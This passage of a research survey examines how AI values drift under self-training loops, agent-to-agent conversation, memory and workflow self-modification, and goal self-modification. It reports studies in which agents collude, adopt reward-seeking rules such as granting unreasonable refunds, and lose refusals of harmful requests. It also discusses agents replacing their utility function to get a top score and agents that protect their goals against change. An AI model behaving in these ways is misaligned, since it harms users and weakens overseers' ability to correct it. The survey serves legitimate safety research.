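The theorem assumes that the model can learn any mixture of answers exactly, which real models can't. But Ferbach and colleagues found much the same behaviour in an image generator. In each round it made 50,000 small pictures, and they used a classifier's scores to select 2,500 for training. When they rewarded pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. When they instead rewarded pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever they showed, the mix of subjects still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier's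 confidence varied with the subject.

They also linked the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on people's preferences, which usually penalizes a model for moving away from its original version. With unlimited candidates, t rounds of the loop have the same effect as this method with a penalty of strength 1/t, so each extra round lets the model move further from the original.

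### What outside data changes

In a second version of the loop, part of each round's training data comes from a fixed source, such as human-made examples or the original model's answers. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r still rises above its starting level, but that the model stays within a limited distance of the source if enough of the data comes from it. With four candidates per pick, the proof requires that share to be more than three-quarters. In their experiment, training on two-thirds real pictures kept the mix of subjects roughly even, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

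They didn't prove that these mixed loops settle. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved it for the same range in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. If the outside share α is greater than (K − 1)/K, the Contraction Mapping Principle applies and the loop converges to a single fixed point from any start. Nobody knows whether the loop must settle when the judge compares a limited number of candidates and the outside share is smaller than this.

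With unlimited candidates, any amount of outside data is enough, as long as it includes some top-scoring answers. An answer's final share is then

α × q(x) / (1 − (1 − α) × e^(r(x)) / c),

where q(x) is its share of the outside data and c is the number that makes the final shares add up to one. Suppose a tenth of the training data comes from outside and contains the three answers from the first example equally. By this formula, their shares settle at about 5, 8 and 87 per cent. The judge's favourite still dominates, but the others survive because the outside data brings them back every round.

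Outside data also limits the damage from small errors in scoring. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge scores one of them 0.001 higher. Without outside data, that answer is 22,000 times as common as the other after 10,000 rounds. If a tenth of the data comes from outside and is split equally between the two, the favoured answer settles at 50.2 per cent of the total. Outside data is less effective against a hostile judge. In the image experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data didn't protect the model from one.

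### Judges that disagree

A loop can also keep some variety without outside data if its judges have different preferences. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies loops that choose a judge at random for each pick. It proves that, under certain conditions, the model keeps giving some answers to suit each judge.

The conditions matter, as a case with two answers shows. One judge scores answer A higher than B by a gap of g, and the other scores B higher by the same gap. The first judge makes the pick with probability q. Working from their update rule, if both answers survive, A's share settles at

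(q × (1 + e^g) − 1) / (e^g − 1).

A minority judge can preserve an answer only if its preference is strong enough. If q is 0.7 and the gap is 5, A settles at 70.3 per cent, close to the first judge's share of the picks. If the gap is only 1, A settles at 93 per cent, and B would disappear if the first judge made more than 73 per cent of the picks.

Falahati and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in an image generator with two judges that favoured different subjects. When the judges had equal influence, the generator ended with the equivalent of about three equally common subjects out of ten. When their influence was split 70–30, it ended with the equivalent of barely more than one. With five equally influential judges, it kept the equivalent of about five. In a simpler simulation, the model converged on a single compromise when the judges' favourites were too similar.

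This arrangement preserves variety the model already has, much as Avida's separate rewards preserved several functions. It adds nothing new, so the loop can still reach a fixed point and stay there.

### Model collapse is a different process

*Model collapse* usually means that a model gets worse after repeated training on its own unfiltered output. Rare content disappears by chance (neutral drift), without a judge rejecting it. If a model gives an answer once in 1,000 tries on average and writes 1,000 answers for the next round of training, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is that answer.

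*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this loss in 2024, when their models' output moved away from the real data and became less varied. A judge can also eliminate rare answers, but it can make a rare answer common if that answer scores well, whereas unfiltered sampling favours no particular answer.

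Researchers have found several ways to avoid model collapse, including adding new answers to the old data instead of replacing it each round, and mixing in fresh real data. They disagree about how much real data a model needs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable without real data and that a high enough share of it is critical for stability. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data, yet concludes that carefully accumulating data can prevent the worst outcomes. These findings are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

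A third remedy is to bring back a checker to select the answers. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic. A model trained on ten million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the original model had learned from, did worse than the original. When a perfect checker selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines checking with accumulation, and it restarts training from the same base model every round so that parameter changes don't build up.

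Checking answers helps in the long run only if the judge is right. Yi and colleagues proved this for a simple statistical model that predicts one quantity from others. With enough data, retraining on the filtered answers makes the model's parameters converge to the judge's estimate of them, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter judge only speeds up the convergence. Suppose a parameter's true value is 10, the judge's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 7. Apart from random noise, the model improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse until it settles at 11.

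Experiments also showed early gains followed by a plateau. An image generator that had seen only 500 real handwritten digits improved greatly over 40 rounds when a well-informed judge kept the best tenth of its output, and it nearly matched one trained on 60,000 real digits. Weaker judges led to an early plateau or a decline. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved and then levelled off. Without filtering, its scores fluctuated around their starting level, so unfiltered training doesn't always cause visible damage within 15 rounds.

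*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes checking as relocating collapse, because in the long run the training data converges towards whatever the judge most prefers. A developer can measure how far that is from the truth on factual questions, but for values there may be no agreed truth to compare it with. A change in values could then look like improvement only because the same judge keeps approving of it.

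### The Price equation

The loop described so far acts on whole answers. George Price's 1970 equation for how the average of a trait changes under natural selection can be used to follow a single value, such as a taste for risk. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the equation for language models.

Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let w be the answer's probability after training divided by its probability before. If the amount of the trait in each answer stays the same, the new average of s is the old average of w × s. Because w averages one, the change is

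E(ws) − E(s) = E(ws) − E(w)E(s) = Cov(w, s).

E is the average over the old answers, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. If the score for the same answer can also change, as it might when the score is measured inside the network, the equation has a second term, E(w × Δs), where Δs is the change in the score.

The covariance can be positive even if the judge doesn't score the trait. In one simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only quality. An unrelated trait rose when it happened to be more common in good answers and fell when it was more common in bad ones, an effect they call hitchhiking.

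They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included another person's suggested answer. The suggestions were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When suggestions are usually right, agreeing with them usually gives the correct answer, so training can also reinforce agreement. The equation closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

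### The Value Dynamics experiment

*Value Dynamics*, the July 2026 experiment, applied the same idea to values in a self-selection loop. It used two small open language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, with about four and seven billion parameters. The researcher first trained versions of them to have one of two values, a preference for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code.

In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the value on separate prompts. For gambling, this was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, the trained model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and the original model rated those answers from 0 to 1 for how insecure they were.

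Two quantities from each round predicted the change. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, and *agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Their product estimates the difference in average value between the kept answers and all six. For example, with a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average 0.2 higher.

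The Price equation explains why this works. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, one for the value and one for w. The effect of w depends on how selective the judge is. If the judge's preferences follow a bell curve, the best two of six answers are on average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted difference is about 0.95 × spread × agreement. Because 0.95 is close to 1, the simple product does well without the multiplier. The multiplier would be larger for a judge that kept the best two of 60.

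Across 367 rounds, the product accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the difference between kept answers and all answers. Training then moved the model close to what the judge had kept. Over 340 rounds, predicting that the next measured value would equal the average of the kept answers gave a typical error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change.

First-round measurements predicted the end of a run well. A forecast that used only those measurements missed the final value by 0.118 on average. A forecast that assumed no change missed it by 0.431, so the values had moved a long way. Forecast error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

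When the researcher added random noise to the forecasts, the simulated runs behaved much like the real ones. They changed direction 1.22 times on average, compared with 1.20 in the real runs, and their final values varied by about the same amount. A range meant to contain 80 per cent of final values contained 89 per cent, so the noise may have been slightly too large.

### Why values stopped moving

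Most of the change came in the first few rounds, and then the values levelled off, as one would expect when answers become less varied. If a model chooses the risky gamble half the time, the spread is 0.5. If it does so 95 per cent of the time, the spread is 0.22, and about three-quarters of its six-answer batches contain only risky answers, so how the judge rates risk makes no difference to which answer is selected from them.

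The judge determines the direction in which a value moves, but the value can move only while the model's answers differ. A model that always chose the safe option would stay cautious even under a judge that favoured risky answers, because there would be no risky answers to select. A value that has stopped moving may therefore have reached the point the judge favours, or it may have stopped elsewhere because the answers no longer differed.

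In one run where variety had disappeared, the researcher added answers from the original model. Variety recovered, and the judge began to move a value that had been stuck. In another run, the preference for risk had risen close to its maximum. The researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answer, and the preference fell, so at least in that run, a value that had almost settled could still be reversed. Each intervention was tested only once, so these results don't show how reliably either one works.

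Agreement could also change while the judge stayed the same. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, some values rose and others fell. A judge responds to many features of an answer. If the risky answers in one run happened to be better written, a judge that favored good writing would keep them, and training would make similar answers more common. A small early difference could therefore send the value in the opposite direction. The forecasts kept agreement at its first-round level, so they couldn't account for these changes, which caused most of the remaining error.

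These results come from small models, short loops and two narrow values. For insecure code, the experiment measured how the models described their habits, not the code they wrote. We also can't tell from a single number whether a whole value system has become simpler, because a model might always choose the risky gamble and still have complicated views about everything else.

The training method may also matter. The loop trained the model only to imitate the kept answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that a model's values come mostly from this kind of training, and that later training on preferences between answers rarely changes them much. Different methods of preference training led to different values even with the same data, so the forecasting rule may need to be adjusted for those methods.

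### When the judge changes too

When a model scores its own answers, training can change how it scores as well as what it answers. Suppose the model has two possible answers and scores each by how often it currently gives it, so an answer with a 51 per cent share scores 0.51. Under the multiplying rule from the first example, that answer's share passes 99 per cent after 13 rounds. If it had started at 49 per cent, the other answer would have won, because the scores favour whichever answer is currently more common.

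A developer could prevent this by keeping a copy of the original model as the judge. That is similar to Lenat's protected layer in Eurisko and has the same drawback.

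## Language-model agents left to interact

Two language models can settle into a pattern just by replying to each other, without a judge or any training. The models' weights stay the same, so only the text changes. Agents that save memories or retrain themselves can carry a change into their next task, so they provide better evidence about drifting values.

### Claude talking to Claude

Anthropic's 2025 system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes tests in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 were free to talk about anything. An Anthropic researcher recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that nearly all such conversations went the same way. The models soon turned to consciousness and philosophy, then thanked each other more and more warmly, and finally reached a state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". A transcript in the forum comment *‘Spiritual bliss’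 attractor state* ends with messages containing little more than the words "perfect stillness".

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, put the frequency of this progression at more than 90 per cent. But the progression depended on the conversation continuing. In system card passages reprinted by Nautilus, Anthropic reported that models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually hadn't reached the spiritual stage.

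Anthropic later ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of seven Claude models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of these tests, gives the most common topic for five of the models.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
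| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity, or putting on an act | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is much lower than 90 per cent, perhaps because each conversation in this test was counted by its main topic. A conversation that began with consciousness but was mostly about gratitude could have been counted under another topic.

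Models from other developers have their own endpoints. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations that began from five open-ended prompts. Each model reached roughly the same endpoint whichever prompt it received. One pair kept repeating the slogan "Different gym, different scale", and another kept saying goodbye.

### How strongly one model pulls another

Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favour and the other against. The two sides were sometimes copies of the same model and sometimes different models. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, then subtracted the average for the topic.

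Debates between copies of the same model started in a shared region and then moved apart, each towards an area typical of its model. The pattern held when neither side had a position to defend, and selected debates returned to similar areas in three repeated runs.

Ko and Geiping also calculated a separation score for each model. They divided the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endpoints. Every model scored above one, but the formula can't give a score below one, and two models with the same set of endpoints would score two. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence that the endpoints differ.

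To measure influence, let a be where model A ends up when it talks to itself, b where model B does, and m where A ends up when it talks to B. The pull on A is

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|².

A value of 0 means A didn't move towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it went all the way. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way towards its partners, while Claude Haiku moved 0.27. Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation itself far more than other models, and its partners started doing so too.

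The models usually influenced each other without becoming alike. Across 17 pairs, the gap between the two models' endpoints shrank by 24 per cent on average. It shrank by 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. The models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's usual endpoint.

Some of the measured pull may be noise. The formula uses the same measurement of a in both differences, so a random error in a makes A appear to move towards B even if B has no effect. This error should be larger for models whose endpoints vary more, which makes it harder to compare how easily different models are swayed.

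### How a small bias becomes a large one

Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the pattern to a small bias that grows as each model responds to a slightly stronger version of it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* studies the same problem by passing text along a chain of models, where a bias too small to notice in one reply can build up.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each reply keeps 90 per cent of the warmth of the previous message and adds one point of its own. Starting from zero, warmth reaches 5.2 after seven replies and 9.6 after 30, and it levels off at 10. Someone who read only one reply would see a bias of one point, a tenth of the level the conversation approaches. If each reply kept only half the previous warmth, it would level off at 2.

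By the same calculation, one model can influence a conversation more than the other. Suppose model A keeps half of the previous message's warmth and adds five points, so two copies of A also end at 10. Model B keeps 90 per cent and adds nothing, so two copies of B end at zero. When A and B talk to each other, A settles at about 9.1 and B at 8.2. B moves most of the way towards A's 10 because it follows its partner more closely.

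Amplification explains the size of the effect but not why Claude's bias was towards gratitude and consciousness. Part of the reason may be that two AI assistants with no task have little to discuss besides being AI assistants. Ko and Geiping also describe a proposal that a model without a human partner falls back on whatever character its training reinforced most. Repetition may also occur because language models tend to continue patterns already in the text. In one experiment Ko and Geiping cite, a model that kept paraphrasing a passage ended up alternating between two versions.

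### Why a conversation says little about values

The models' weights affect where a conversation ends up, so a stable endpoint reveals something about a model. But a model's favourite topic doesn't show how it ranks outcomes. For example, two copies of Claude may talk about consciousness for 20 turns without showing whether either would put that topic ahead of a user's request. Conversations that the models could end are more informative because they at least involved a choice, and the models usually chose to stop before reaching the best-known part of the pattern.

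Style and opinion can also change separately. After every turn, Ko and Geiping had each model answer a questionnaire about the debate topic. Copies of Grok arguing opposite sides came to write similarly, but their stated opinions stayed apart. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it during the debate. The opinions of models with no assigned side settled at different levels but didn't become more and more extreme.

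If an agent saved the conversation and read it before its next task, a temporary habit could start to affect its decisions. If the developer trained the agent on the conversation, the habit could become part of its weights.

### Learning the wrong lesson from experience

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested how an agent's record of past rewards affects its later choices. In one experiment, language models solved mathematics problems either directly, which lost them 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which lost them 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on a simple problem, or 10 on a hard one.

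Han and colleagues trained two versions of the model Qwen3-4B to use the tool when appropriate. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the models worked on simple problems, kept a record of the results, and then took a test of hard problems.

| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after five rounds |
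|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The extra training had made the models better at hard problems, but after five rounds both trained versions did slightly worse than the original. Their weights hadn't changed since training, so the difference came from the record they read before each test.

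Han and colleagues describe this as a shift away from human-aligned objectives, but the agents may have kept the same objective, a high score, and drawn the wrong conclusion about how to reach it. Their experience consisted of simple problems, where the tool was rarely worth using. If it had included hard problems, they might have reached the opposite conclusion.

### When a group tips

In a second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B played a game for three rounds. Each agent decided whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. The other agents' capital didn't change. After each round, all the agents saw what the others had done and the result.

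Colluding benefits an agent on average only if it has a better than even chance of success. When success required at least four colluders, GRPO training reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 per cent. If the agents chose independently at the lower rate, a colluder would have a 48 per cent chance of finding the three partners it needed. If success required six colluders, it would have only a 6 per cent chance of finding the necessary five partners.

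The groups behaved much as this calculation suggests. When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, early successes led more agents to collude. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged them, and the rate of collusion often fell almost to zero. In one game with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

Experience could therefore undo the training or reinforce it. Universal collusion and no collusion are both simple states, but only the first is misaligned. Three rounds are too few to tell whether either state would last.

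Training held up better in a third experiment, in which eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds. Some had instructions to push it up and the others to push it down. Models without special training increasingly broke their instructions as the rounds passed, but a version trained with DPO rarely broke them in any round.

### Slow decline and sudden change

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for unintended harm from agents changing their own weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

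Updates to weights and updates to memory changed behaviour at different speeds. Two small models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks that they wrote and solved. Their share of safe responses to harmful requests declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

The memory experiment used a simulated customer-service agent that kept a record of its actions and ratings for 100 rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. In the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. Shao and colleagues tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds, so they couldn't tell exactly when it changed, but the events in the log are a plausible cause.

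In another experiment, a coding agent based on a large Qwen model worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down useful strategies. It had refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but refused 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

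Some of the fall may have come from the presence of a long text about coding, regardless of the lessons in it. Shao and colleagues compared the agent with one that had no memory, so they couldn't separate this effect from the effect of the lessons. A better comparison would have been an agent with an equally long record of unrelated coding advice. Either way, deleting the memory should restore the original behaviour, because the weights hadn't changed.

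In the workflow experiment, an automatic search for better coding performance settled on a workflow that wrote three answers and combined them into one. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although the agent's weights and memory did not change. This happened partly because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, including more detailed harmful ones. That step ranks possible answers, so it is part of the agent's value system even though it lies outside the model.

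The tool experiments are weaker evidence about values. Agents often wrote insecure tools, and even the best model rejected only 7 per cent of outside tools that contained hidden malicious code. An agent may accept such a tool because it fails to notice the danger rather than because it cares less about safety.

### The Moltbook trilemma

These experiments show that self-modification can make agents less safe, but not that it must. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that no society of agents can keep evolving, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged at the same time. They use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example.

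They represent human standards by an ideal distribution, π*, which specifies how often each possible output should appear. Let Θₜ be the complete state of the society after t rounds. Isolation means that the next state depends only on the current one, so human standards can influence the future only through what the society already contains:

π* → Θₜ → Θₜ₊₁.

The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data-processing inequality then gives

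I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

Someone who knows Θₜ learns nothing more about π* from Θₜ₊₁, so the two states together contain exactly as much information about π* as Θₜ alone. They also contain at least as much as Θₜ₊₁ alone, so Θₜ₊₁ can't contain more information about π* than Θₜ does.

The inequality is trivial unless there is some uncertainty about what human standards are. If π* is a single fixed distribution, both sides are zero from the start. Even with this uncertainty, the inequality rules out only a gain in information, so the amount of information could stay the same forever.

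A society could keep all its information by storing an exact copy of its original model while everything else evolved. Wang and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, comparing the agents with the original model at regular intervals and undoing changes that go too far. A society that stored the original and ran the comparison itself would still meet their definition of isolation. Their remedy may therefore offer a way around the trilemma, provided that the agents cannot alter the copy or the comparison, just as Eurisko could not alter its protected code.

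### From lost information to lost safety

An agent can also retain information about human standards without behaving safely. If it reversed all its preferences, it would behave in the opposite way but contain just as much information as before, since anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the original preferences.

In the theory of Wang and colleagues, agents can select their own training data, so their behaviour can also become safer without new information. Like the model that scored its own answers, an agent might favour whichever kind of answer it already gives more often. It would then become safer if most of its answers were safe at the start, and less safe if most were unsafe.

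Wang and colleagues' conclusion that safety decays also depends on an argument about rare outputs. If a kind of safe answer has probability p, a sample of N answers will contain none of that kind with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np). They then assume that when no similar answer appears in the sample, training makes this kind of answer less likely.

This is reasonable for a round in which the answer is missing, but it doesn't show that the answer's share declines on average. In the earlier example of model collapse, 37 per cent of samples of 1,000 lacked a one-in-1,000 answer. The other samples contained it 1.58 times on average, so the average across all samples was still one. If the agent copies these proportions, the expected share doesn't fall, although neutral drift may still eliminate the answer.

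The argument also applies only to behaviour that is rare in the training sample. If one answer in 100 is a particular kind of refusal and the agent samples 10,000 answers, the chance that the sample contains no such refusals is less than e^(−100). A safeguard against an unusual danger is more likely to be lost, because the agents may rarely need it while they talk among themselves.

Despite these objections, the claim is still right that an isolated society can't learn anything about human values that it didn't contain at the start. If people come to care more about privacy, the society's agents can't find out, and their old standards may become unsafe even if the agents preserve them perfectly.

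### What happened on Moltbook and in the laboratory

Wang and colleagues give examples of unsafe or strange behaviour on Moltbook, which is a poor test of isolation. They describe it as a closed community in one place and as open-ended in another, and one of their examples starts with a post they attribute to a user. They also chose individual cases and didn't count how common each kind was.

Their laboratory tests used the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In one system, a question-writing agent and an answering agent trained each other. In the other, agents shared what they learned through memory. Both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. In the first system, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from one to five.

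This is evidence that the two systems became less safe. But Wang and colleagues didn't run matching systems that received outside correction, so they can't attribute the decline to isolation. A starting score of 3.6 means the attacks already worked well on the original model.

### Losing a target is not reaching a simple one

Even if an isolated society always moved away from human standards, that wouldn't tell us where it would go. Wang and colleagues measure its distance from π* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

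D = Σ π*(z) × ln(π*(z) / Pₜ(z)),

where Pₜ(z) is the share of output z after t rounds. Suppose the ideal is to give two safe answers half the time each. One society drifts until it gives them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. Another gives each of them 30 per cent of the time and spreads the remaining 40 per cent over 1,000 new answers. The divergence is 0.51 in both cases. The first society has lost variety, while the second has gained a great deal of it.

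The first society also never gives an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues call this kind of loss "safe-mode collapse" and count it as a decline in safety because the agents no longer behave as the ideal requires. In an extreme case, agents would refuse every request with the same sentence. They would be useless but fairly harmless, and much closer to a simple fixed point than agents that kept inventing new ways to cause harm.

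The examples from Moltbook are mixed. One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same bland compliment about software, which looks like collapse. Others at least began by adding something, building up doctrines and scriptures for an invented religion called Crustafarianism or discussing a new language with 256 basic symbols.

### Drift without an attacker

Many experiments on self-modifying agents involve an attacker who plants harmful material, which makes it hard to know what would happen without one. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents ordinary tasks as personal assistants, with no attacker, and let them edit their instructions, memory or tools. It gave the same safety tests to these agents and to paired agents that couldn't edit anything.

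Across all the test prompts that Das and colleagues tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times, or 32 per cent, while the paired agents failed 833 times, or 24 per cent. In the final set of 720 tests, the self-modifying agents failed 316 times and the paired agents never did. This is partly because Das and colleagues had searched for tests that the paired agent would pass and the self-modifying agent would fail. The experiment shows that drift can occur without an attacker, but not how often ordinary use would cause it.

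Many failures came from rules that had lost their conditions. An agent that learned to combine information from several sources for one task might then do so for every task, including ones where it should have kept the information private. Losing a condition makes a value system simpler in one respect. But the agents also added rules and procedures, and Das and colleagues didn't measure whether the whole system became simpler or more complex.

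In their October 2026 survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that the work they cite on harmful experience and self-improvement doesn't establish how common drift is without an attacker. They treat the Moltbook trilemma as a constraint for designers to consider rather than a universal law. They point out that a long conversation can lead to harm without any lasting change in the agent, so tests should measure harm and lasting change separately.

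To isolate drift, they propose giving an agent an ordinary mixture of successes, failures, refusals and corrections while keeping its permissions and a set of safety questions fixed. The researchers would record every change the agent considered, including those it rejected. They would then compare its answers with those it gave at the start:

BDₜ = d(b(A₀), b(Aₜ)).

Here b(Aₜ) is the agent's list of answers after t updates, d is a distance measure chosen in advance, and BD is boundary drift. If d counts changed answers and 12 of 100 have changed, the drift is 12. Some of those changes may be improvements, so researchers also need to check which answers were right.

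This measure alone wouldn't show whether the agent had settled. An agent whose drift stayed at 12 might have stopped changing, or it might differ from the original on a different set of 12 answers every week. Comparing each version with the one before it, as well as with the original, would distinguish the two cases.

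## Agents that design their successors

In most of the systems discussed so far, values changed through chance, selection or unexamined habits. Before making a change, a more capable agent could predict how the changed version would behave and refuse if it disliked the result. If agents did this well, their values might hardly drift at all.

### The case against drift

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the best-known version of this argument. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) describes tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless something counteracts them, including a tendency to protect its current goals. Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk* that a change of goals affects everything an agent does from then on. Suppose an agent loves books, and an arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. If the agent foresees that it would then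 destroy the books it wants to keep, it will refuse, because it judges the suggestion by its current goals.

Omohundro also expects self-improving agents to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all its money travelling in circles. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids such losses must act as if it had a *utility function*, a formula that gives every outcome a score. Omohundro therefore thinks very different agents will end up with the same kind of design, in which the utility function is explicit and well guarded. But their goals can still differ. One agent's utility function might depend only on chess wins, while another's depends on thousands of considerations.

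Omohundro lists three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting the stored function to equal zero. It might simplify its values by deleting parts of a very large utility function to save storage, if it expected never to need them. Or it might make its values more complex by adding a desire for revenge, so that others would believe its threats. Omohundro considers the first two unlikely in practice. Even so, a careful agent might delete part of its values on purpose, and it could lose something important if it misjudged what it would need.

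### An agent offered an easier goal

Tom Everitt and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action affects the world and also sets the agent's utility function for the next step. They found that the way the agent calculates an action's value determines whether it protects its goals.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It finds a bug that lets it type a command instead, replacing its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Suppose that, by its original goal, good play earns 0.6 per step on average and careless play earns 0.1. Suppose also that each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. A steady reward of r is then worth

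r × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10r.

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping the chess goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current goal, allowing for how the change will affect its actions | 6 | 1 |

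The hedonistic agent switches from the chess goal to one that any move satisfies. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch by accident. The realistic agent sees that it would have no reason to play well after switching, so it keeps the chess goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original goal, every later version will too. Suppose the current version acts optimally, and a possible successor would make a worse choice after some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of happening, so this successor has a lower expected value than one that always chooses the best action. The agent therefore won't pick it. The same reasoning applies to each later version.

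The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Its successors may also have different preferences about situations they would never get themselves into, because those preferences don't affect what they do.

The proof does not require the original goal to be simple. If the errand agent were realistic and had 100 goals with exceptions, it would protect all of them, except where a change made no difference to its choices. Its values would be at a fixed point as complex as the values it started with. That fixed point would not be an attractor, because an agent that started with other values would keep those instead. A realistic agent would not protect the simplest goal, which gives every outcome a score of 1, because any new goal would look just as good to it.

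Only the hedonistic agents collapse. The chess player ends up with a goal that rates every outcome the same, and it has no reason to return to its old one. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its score.

### Where goal preservation can fail

The proof assumes the agent knows what each modification will do. Real agents have to guess, and the earlier work on bounded agents showed that small errors at each step can add up to a large change in values.

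Copying errors are less of a problem for these agents than for organisms. Suppose an agent stores three copies of its written goals, and each binary digit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any one copy. If the agent uses the majority value for each digit, the chance of getting a digit wrong is about three in a trillion. But this protects only the stored text. A successor built on a different neural network may interpret the same text differently, and comparing copies won't reveal that.

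Many agents also have no explicit utility function to copy. Omohundro accepts that designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm, and expects the system to work out what they are and write them down. Doing so could itself cause drift. Suppose the errand agent has learned from thousands of deliveries to treat some medicines as more urgent than others. If it writes this down as "deliver medicines first" and gives the rule to its successor, most of what it learned is lost, and the successor may then preserve the cruder rule perfectly.

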